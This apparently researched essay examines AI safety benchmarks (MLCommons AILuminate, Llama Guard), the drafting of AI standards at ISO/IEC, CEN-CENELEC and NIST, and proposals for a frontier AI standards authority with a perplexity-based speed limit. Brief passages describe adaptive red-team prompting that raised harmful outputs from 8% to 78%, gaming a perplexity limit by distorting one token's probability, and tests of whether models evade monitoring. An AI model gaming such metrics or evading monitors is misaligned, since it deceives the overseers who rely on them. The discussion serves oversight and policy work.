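A shared set of hazard categories does not guarantee equal protection against each hazard either. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 2 missed 4% of unsafe responses about violent crimes, but 26% to 28% of those about indiscriminate weapons, child exploitation, sex crimes and self-harm.

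### A harm that falls between two categories

Vidgen and colleagues wanted every prompt to fit exactly one category, so that no failure would count twice. They put help with making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon under indiscriminate weapons, but they put encouraging someone to use one under violent crimes, along with terrorism.

A terrorist group's request for help making nerve gas fits both the terrorism and weapons categories. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that many requests about these weapons are connected to terrorism, but they left that connection out of their weapons prompts.

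The weapons test had 2,290 prompts. Suppose a chatbot refuses all of them but would help with 100 terrorist requests that the test leaves out. Its rate of unsafe answers is 0%, which gets the best grade, "low risk". If the test had included those requests, the rate would have been 100 / 2,390, or about 4.2%. That is about 14 times the 0.3% rate of the model that MLCommons used for comparison, and any rate more than four times that model's got the worst grade, "high risk".

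A chatbot that refuses to explain nerve gas to an anonymous user will probably refuse a terrorist too, so this example is unlikely. It shows how a gap in the categories can hide a failure, but nobody has measured how many failures the gap hides.

Version 1.0 still assigns each prompt to one category and counts any unsafe answer under that category. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the defamation grade falls and the grade for non-violent crimes stays the same. The failure still counts toward the overall grade. Ghosh and colleagues list this single-category scoring among the benchmark's limitations.

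### Harms that people report

Most chatbot benchmarks start with a list of hazard categories and then look for prompts to match it. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) calls the ones it reviews "all top-down" for this reason. The alternative is to derive the categories from real conversations or incidents. Vidgen and colleagues conceded that their prompts might not be very realistic, because they had no reliable data on the harms that chatbots cause.

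In *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune and colleagues collected publicly reported failures of chatbots in use and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. Misinformation was one of Weidinger's six areas, but AILuminate has no category for it.

*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) looked at younger users. MLCommons had designed version 0.5 around an adult talking to a general-purpose assistant, but a survey that Kong cites found that 72% of American adolescents had used AI companions. Kong took a first list of risks from five guides by psychologists and child-safety organisations, then searched two AI incident databases by keyword and found about 250 reports, of which 90 were relevant. The final taxonomy has six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships.

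Kong tested only the education category. A language model wrote 65 unsafe prompts that a student might type, based on 13 incidents, and 65 harmless ones. Kong then ran all 130 through three Llama Guard filters, which caught between 48% and 51% of the unsafe prompts. All three missed a prompt that asked for the answers to science questions before an exam.

The result reflects the category list more than the filters' skill. Of the 65 unsafe prompts, 37 concerned cheating, which is not a Llama Guard category. The three filters were Meta's original model, which has six categories, and two third-generation models with a longer list, but the longer list made almost no difference. Some people would also dispute that a chatbot should treat cheating as a safety problem. The prompts were written by a model rather than students, and 13 incidents are a small sample.

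Kong's search gives less support to the idea that experts' lists miss real harms, because most of the 90 incidents fitted categories already in the guides. Kong attributes this to the databases, which mainly record extreme cases and so may miss the same everyday harms that experts miss. The larger gap was between what child-safety experts worry about and what the chatbot benchmark covers.

AILuminate also cannot detect harms that build up over a long conversation, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, because it scores one reply to one prompt. Kong cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that safety evaluations still do not match how people use AI and are harmed by it.

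### Whether benchmarks favour certain methods

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compared AI benchmarks with IQ tests. Both require someone to decide which tasks matter, and they argued that this choice is partly ethical even when it looks technical. They also warned of path dependence, in which a benchmark leads researchers to develop methods that do well on it, and the success of those methods then makes the benchmark look like the right thing to measure. They cited earlier work on the role of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, in the rise of deep learning.

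Their argument is philosophical and concerns benchmarks in general. Blili-Hamelin later co-authored the MLCommons 0.5 paper with many others, so the people who built that benchmark had access to the criticism.

Meta and MLCommons used each other's early work. MLCommons graded the answers to its first prompts with the original Llama Guard, which Meta had trained on its own six categories. In the same month, Meta released a filter trained on MLCommons's list of hazard categories. MLCommons again included Llama Guard among the candidate graders for version 1.0.

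The choice of grader mattered because it determined what counted as unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 27,045 of 560,170 answers, or 4.8%. Human reviewers then checked 660 flagged answers and 660 passed ones, and found that 54% of the flagged answers and 13% of the passed ones were unsafe. If those rates held for all the answers, Llama Guard caught about 15,000 unsafe ones and missed about 71,000. This is a rough estimate, because MLCommons did not draw the sample in proportion to the full set. Vidgen and colleagues considered Llama Guard good enough for a trial version and told readers not to use the grades to judge any model's safety.

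For version 1.0, MLCommons took steps to remove this circularity. Several models grade each answer together, partly to prevent a developer's grader from biasing results toward its own chatbot. MLCommons trained some of them on human judgements made under its own definitions. It keeps the combination secret because a company could otherwise install the graders as a filter and get a perfect score.

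The format of the test may still favour some defences over others, because fixed prompts reward chatbots that refuse familiar requests. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval let a program adjust its prompts after each attempt, and the share of prompts that drew out harmful behaviour rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. PRISM Eval develops this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the result.

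### What a shared list makes comparable

Supporters of a shared list reply that separate lists make comparison almost impossible. Inan and colleagues had trouble comparing Llama Guard with older filters because the categories did not match. For example, Perspective API, a widely used filter for online comments, had no category for weapons or self-harm. The same argument appears in the distillation recipe, along with the point that a home-made list gives other researchers nothing to cite.

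Meta's own results show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives F1 scores for four filters on three datasets, each labelled using a different list.

| Filter | Meta's test (MLCommons categories) | OpenAI's dataset | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.347 | 0.788 | 0.284 |
| MDJudge | Not reported | 0.768 | 0.849 |
| GPT-4 | 0.796 | 0.842 | 0.802 |

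OpenAI's filter scored nearly as well as Llama Guard 2 on OpenAI's own dataset but far lower on the other two. MDJudge, whose developers trained it partly on BeaverTails, scored higher than Llama Guard 2 on that dataset but lower on OpenAI's. The datasets also differ in their prompts, so the category lists cannot explain all of the difference in scores. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored about the same on all three, but it wrongly flagged between 9% and 26% of the harmless items.

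A shared list solves this problem only if everyone uses the same version. An elections score from a filter with the 13 original categories does not measure the same thing as AILuminate's score for specialised advice, even though both sets of categories trace back to MLCommons. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes results to give the version number and to label scores from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

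Vidgen and colleagues also checked 17 other taxonomies for counterparts to their seven tested categories. Their table shows five taxonomies that cover all seven, seven that miss one, two that miss two, and one each that miss three, four and five. Their summary gives only four with full coverage, which leaves one taxonomy out of the count. Many of the matches behind this apparently broad agreement are loose. For example, one list's "illegal activities" counts as covering child exploitation, weapons and three other categories.

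The comparison also measures only how much of the MLCommons list appears in other taxonomies. It doesn't count hazards they list that MLCommons left out, and nearly all 17 have some. Four of them, including a later one by Weidinger's team, list misinformation.

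## Who writes formal AI standards and what changes in drafting

MLCommons held no public comment period on its hazard list. Formal standards bodies consult outsiders before publishing, so their drafts should be a better test of whether consultation changes the first authors' choices. The main drafting of AI standards takes place in an international committee, a European committee and an American government agency.

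### Three ways of making a standard

ISO and IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies with one vote each. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge counted 51 participating and 26 observing members in November 2025, and 82 AI standards published or in development. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), SC 42 works on proposals its members have approved rather than setting its own agenda. Most of its standards cost money to read.

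In June 2021 the European organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a committee called JTC 21, which now writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked it to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Working groups write the drafts and national bodies vote on them. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the law. Companies that follow a standard gain the presumption of conformity only after the Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

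JTC 21 can often start from an SC 42 text. Its terms of reference, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, require it to consider adopting international standards, and about 20 of SC 42's projects overlap with its plan. People who draft an international standard may therefore also be drafting a European one that carries legal weight.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works differently because it is a government agency. Its staff write a draft, invite comments and decide which to accept, without a vote. Its best-known AI text, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary guidance. NIST also tries to contribute early to the work of the standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi describe how it prepares "zero drafts", preliminary texts written with outside help, to speed up that work.

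### Counting the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members and their employers, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, identified 143 participants for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name, included people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles.

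| Employer | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

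The researchers assumed that each group was equally likely to advertise its membership, but a consultant looking for clients may have more reason to mention the committee online than a civil servant does. The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at over 300, and Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of more than 1,000. These totals probably count different things, such as active experts in one case and everyone registered in another.

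In its first reply, which Corporate Europe Observatory quoted, the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said that civil society was better represented than in other areas of safety regulation. But a year later it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say how many members had answered.

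The two counts could describe the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry. If its 24 consultants had called themselves independent in the questionnaire, the corporate share of its own sample would be 38%. The disagreement may therefore depend on whom the consultants represent, which they do not have to declare. Some of the group's sources said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

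### Seats and influence

National delegations cast the votes in JTC 21, so the national committees behind them matter as much as the European one. Industry accounted for 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch AI committee and more than half the members of the French and British committees. Civil society accounted for about 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one.

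These totals are a poor guide to who does the work. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

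A multinational can also join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same point and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders must present the position their national body has agreed, but they can still influence how that body reaches it.

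Organisations representing small businesses, trade unions and consumers have some formal power in JTC 21, although they cannot vote. A small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays towards their costs, with an average of €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions across all their standards work.

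Trade union and small business organisations have less access at the international level. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused their requests to take part, according to a European forum that Hennessy and Mügge quote. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that countries in the Global South often abstain from votes. There is no recent count of SC 42's members by employer. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources called SC 42 almost entirely a Big Tech committee, but the latest ISO figures the group could cite date from 2004, when industry and consultants together made up about half of participants.

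Most of the companies that dominate these committees did not write the first frontier safety frameworks. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent, because they have not traditionally done standards work and their products function without shared standards. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei have much more experience with standards work.

### Influence before there is a draft

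Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has long experience in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper it is for the company to comply.

Experts on AI policy regard this kind of early influence as common. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, more than named any other. The interviews covered American policy on general-purpose AI as a whole, and they record the experts' beliefs, not how often agenda-setting occurs.

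Individual researchers, as well as companies, have tried to influence standards. In an essay written while NIST was drafting its framework, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung urged AI safety researchers to join standards bodies before the important decisions were made. They described a typical American sequence in which a loose network of industry experts agrees on good practice, a private body turns it into a standard, and a law then refers to that standard. Leung and Anderljung later co-wrote the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities that resembles the later company frameworks. A comment under the essay pointed to safety researchers who were already sending NIST advice on high-consequence risks.

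The organisation that hosts a process can also set its agenda. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society attended the November 2023 workshop where NIST began planning a consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalled that one of the proposed working groups was called Society and Technology. Oduro asked NIST to have every group consider civil society's concerns, such as bias and discrimination. NIST did not, and turned the Society and Technology group into one on Safety and Security.

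This account comes from one participant, Oduro, who was arguing for the side that lost. If it is right, NIST removed a subject from the consortium's structure before anyone had drafted text on it. Public comment on later drafts could do little to change that, as with the subjects missing from the 1993 draft of the Federal Criteria.

### How Europe changed an international standard

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work, is the clearest case of a committee rewriting an early contributor's text. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42 and later served as JTC 21's editor on the same subject. An expert who sat on both committees said American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system.

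Other members objected that the text did not fit the law. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. "Risk" in the ISO text means risk to the organisation, but in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO meaning, a company could have weighed the cost of protecting people against its own lost profit.

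JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act. This redefines "risk". The American companies did not get the standard they wanted, but the drafting still started from their text.

The law probably contributed more to the change than open discussion did. The same expert said nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until JTC 21 members read it alongside the Act. JTC 21's membership is also more varied than SC 42's, so the effect of the law is hard to separate from the effect of the membership. But a European standard with the old definition would have failed the Commission's review regardless of who sat on the committee.

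It may also be an unusual case. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. The committee's published plan named an editor for each of seven of the ISO/IEC texts, and six of those editors worked for companies.

### Delays and the small drafting group

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose because they preferred international standards, but offered no proof. The consensus rule slows committees even when nobody is stalling, as the evidence from internet standards showed.

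Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that attempts to include more people had also slowed AI standards down, because some newcomers could not attend regularly and reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Reopening a question gives people a chance to change the first drafters' choices, but JTC 21 did not have the time, since the Commission had wanted the standards in 2025.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC announced "exceptional measures". They paused the normal consensus process for six of the most delayed drafts and gave these to a small drafting group, which would finish them before returning them to the working groups.

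Hennessy and Mügge call the step unprecedented. They suggest that if the Commission pressed for it, that would be exceptional interference, but they could not establish whether it did. National bodies in the United States and Europe expressed concern. The working groups would receive a nearly finished text with little time to change it, so whoever joined the small group gained much of the advantage of a first author.

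The measures had not produced a usable standard by February 2026, when the Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gap.

Outsiders cannot easily check what changed in these drafts. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry on each finished draft but keep working documents confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the committee's agendas, minutes and membership were still not public. The Commission argued that drafts are not yet law and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

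Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record with the European Commission (2026) reply. Two days later, she still asked the Commission for more openness, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What changed after public comment at NIST

NIST publishes its drafts, so anyone can compare an early text with a late one. Its first draft of the AI Risk Management Framework, from March 2022, sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into three classes: technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations over the whole project. The final version replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics, such as "safe" and "secure and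 resilient". The framework's core kept the same four functions for managing risk, called govern, map, measure and manage.

NIST followed a similar pattern with the framework's companion for generative AI, the *Generative AI Profile*, releasing a draft in April 2024 and the final version that July.

| April 2024 draft | July 2024 final | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information | CBRN information or capabilities | Redefinition: wider |
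| Dangerous or violent recommendations | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Redefinition: hateful content added |
| Toxicity, bias and homogenisation | Harmful bias and homogenisation | Redefinition: toxicity no longer in the name |
| Environmental | Environmental impacts | Clearer name |
| Eight others, including information integrity, data privacy and intellectual property | The same eight | None |
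| More than 400 suggested actions | Just over 200 suggested actions | About half removed |

NIST kept the same 12 risk categories but removed about half of the actions it had suggested for dealing with them. This gave commenters who found the draft too long much of what they wanted, but it did not satisfy any who wanted a different set of risks.

NIST's staff might have shortened the document without being asked, so the comments did not necessarily cause the changes that followed them. The staff also had less than three months between the two versions, which left little time to rethink the categories. NIST may have kept the 12 subjects because most commenters agreed with them. Still, the Orange Book also kept its ranked classes after public comment.

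### Revision by government order

A government can directly target subjects that public comment tends to leave unchanged. In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

The plan shows that a government can ask for references to be removed without having to demonstrate that they are technically wrong or win over a committee. It concerned the main framework, but the generative AI profile has categories close to the three subjects, covering information integrity, harmful bias and homogenisation, and environmental impacts. If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, it could affect a quarter of the categories, whereas the profile's comment period had removed none. How far NIST's text changes depends on how its staff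 carry out the request, and a later administration could reverse it just as quickly.

Such changes can also begin before any government order. NIST dropped the Society and Technology group while setting up the consortium, well before the change of administration in January 2025. Oduro also criticised the AI Safety Institute's 2025 successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for leaving out bias and discrimination altogether.

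The Commission has more limited powers over JTC 21. It can refuse to cite a standard, as its ruling on ISO/IEC 42001 implied it would, but it cannot write the technical content. It must give reasons that refer to a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states. This makes its interventions more predictable than an instruction to delete particular subjects. They can also strengthen a standard, as the stricter meaning of "risk" did.

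A 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation law lets only delegates of national standards bodies take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held too many votes, particularly in the telecoms body ETSI, and it left ETSI out when it asked for the AI standards. Multinationals can join several national bodies, so the amendment limits their direct votes more than their influence.

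In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a co-author named Shaw propose that the Commission go further and preside over the writing of politically contested digital standards as "common specifications". The AI Act allows common specifications as a fallback, but the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use them for now. Hennessy and Mügge, however, warn that open interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards in general.

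The rules may soon change again. Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law that gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI their official role.

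## How founders set the rules of a new AI standards body

ISO, CEN and NIST had settled their procedures long before they took up AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Because it is new, its founders will choose its members, budget and voting rules as well as its first standards.

### From a federal plan to a private one

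In April 2026 Mark Thomas argued in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, that the federal government should supervise a self-regulatory body for AI companies, as it already does for stockbrokers. Google's June proposal for federal rules adopted that structure, according to Thomas (2026). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a Frontier AI Standards Body. Three AI companies' joint work on a standards body grew out of this essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's essay seems to have been more influential than Thomas's earlier article.

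Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Joining would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Independent technical experts would sit on the board, industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who rarely agree, both praised the plan.

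The White House considered a similar proposal, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

Later that month the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) wrote that the authority would reportedly decide how developers should test models before release, how they should report safety incidents and who may audit them. The reports did not explain how the authority would enforce its decisions.

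On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

There seems to have been no public news of a launch by early December. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on shared limits but did not say who would check that companies kept to them.

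### What FINRA does

The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. WLF (2026) quotes Thomas's summary of FINRA's key features: mandatory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can direct or veto what it does, which is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Cato Institute (2026), FINRA and its predecessors have relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms and even expel members, while the SEC reviews the rules.

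The plan reported in September leaves out the supervising agency. It probably also leaves out mandatory membership, because a private body cannot stop a company that refuses to join from releasing a model.

FINRA's history suggests that the supervising agency matters. Its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz found in public price data that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to look into this properly and that dealers had too much influence over it. Under pressure from the SEC, the association agreed to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry.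 An AI authority without a supervisor would have no agency to force such a change, and if it also kept its test results secret, outsiders could not use them to find problems.

FINRA has critics on the American right even though it has a supervisor. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner article in favour of such a body for AI, notes that the newspaper had called these bodies opaque and unaccountable less than a year earlier.

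### Who pays

Hassabis wrote that industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power. If three companies each pay a third of the budget, any one of them can threaten to remove a third of the staff. A company may never have to make the threat, since the staff will know who pays them.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this to credit ratings. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article proposes separating three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. Companies would also sign multi-year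 agreements tying their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

The weak point is the outside money, because Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide it. A legally required fee proportional to revenue would still come from the industry, but no company could withhold it. The arrangement would also create new early contributors. MLCommons, for example, already has a list of chatbot hazards, which could easily end up built into any tools it made for everybody.

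### Who sits on the board

Suppose the board has nine seats and the three founding companies hold one each. If changing the charter takes a three-quarters majority, or seven votes, the six other members cannot change it without a founder's vote. If it takes a two-thirds majority, their six votes are enough. The founders hold a third of the seats in both cases, so outsiders should look at the voting threshold as closely as at the list of members.

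FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives. According to Nguyen and colleagues, critics still worry about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Requiring members to declare past employers and clients, and limiting their terms, would make drift easier to see and reverse. Declarations matter at JTC 21, for example, because nobody outside the committee can tell whom its consultants represent.

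Nguyen and colleagues also want seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. They expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body. Adding these seats after the founders have settled the rules would be harder, because existing members would have to vote to dilute their own power.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

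The definition of "frontier developer" determines which companies must take the tests and probably which ones help set the rules. A broad definition could impose costs that are heavy for small companies but minor for the founders, while a narrow one could let a serious competitor avoid the rules.

Rules usually use computing power to decide which AI models they cover. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If the authority copied California's threshold, it could miss some of the most capable models in the world. A company as efficient as Anthropic might not count as a frontier developer at all if it had no larger models.

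A threshold based on capability would stay relevant longer. The authority could cover any model that scores within a set distance of the current leader on an agreed test. The founders would still choose the test, but the threshold would then change without a vote. Smaller developers could join the drafting without paying full fees, which would partly address the complaint by Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, about who gets to take part.

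### Which dangers it tests for

Hassabis's list of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities closely matches what the founders' own frameworks already cover, so their existing tests would need little change. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose protected funding for assessments of people's rights. A topic with no budget can stay on a list for years without anyone testing for it.

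Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than in most standards work. If a test shows that a model can build a dangerous weapon, governments may classify the result. Outsiders then cannot judge whether a category identifies real dangers or whether its threshold is right. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details. They argue that secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

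They also want the body to have the authority to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than one model's score on one day, and to state openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Its charter would require it to revise its methods regularly, which would make revision routine. The managers of the Orange Book, by contrast, saw reopening the text as a threat to the agreement behind it.

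### Who certifies the auditors

The authority's first list of approved auditors could shape AI auditing for a long time. If the authority requires experience testing frontier models, only auditors whom companies have already given access could qualify, because companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

The authority could assign auditors itself to stop companies from picking lenient ones, as vendors could under the Common Criteria. It could also publish how often each auditor finds a serious problem, although a low rate might only mean that the auditor had checked safer models. New auditors could qualify by repeating an old audit on a model the company has kept, so that they would not need experience to get access and access to get experience.

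Nguyen and colleagues add conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators, so that people do not treat the work as a step towards a job at an AI company. An auditor who hopes to work for Google has a reason to be lenient with it.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

The founders are already arguing about how a new authority should measure a model's progress. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

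Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

If a model gives the three words of a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprise is 1, 2 and 3 bits, since each halving of the probability adds one bit. The average, 2 bits, is called the loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 2² = 4, the same as if the model had given each word a probability of 1/4. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 4/3 bits and a perplexity of about 2.5.

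Pachocki argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a lot of data, so people should watch progress in prediction. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He published OpenAI's own figures and accepted that they would help competitors.

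*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that pre-training perplexity has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Pachocki listed four difficulties with the measure, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises: companies' figures are hard to compare, the measure has no direct link to particular dangers, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

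### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

His main objection was that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table uses the figures Faisal reported, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The last column assumes a limit that forbids any loss below 0.89.

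| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

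Kaplan also thought companies could manipulate a model's perplexity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. A model that averages 2 bits of surprise over 100 words has a perplexity of 4. If the company trains it to treat one of those words as almost impossible, with a surprise of 32 bits, the average rises to (99 × 2 + 32) / 100 = 2.3 bits and the perplexity to about 4.9. The model would then pass a rule against perplexity below 4.5, although it predicts the other 99 words as well as before. Larsen and colleagues gave a cruder example, a model that can never write the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity.

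He still worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he saw a greater risk of models learning the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: a capability score taken after all training, the results of tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

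Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some independent evidence on the size of the gap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If frontier scores would otherwise rise by 10 points in a year, they would rise by about 5 under a perplexity limit. The result may not carry over to the leading companies, which would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit stopped them from lowering perplexity.

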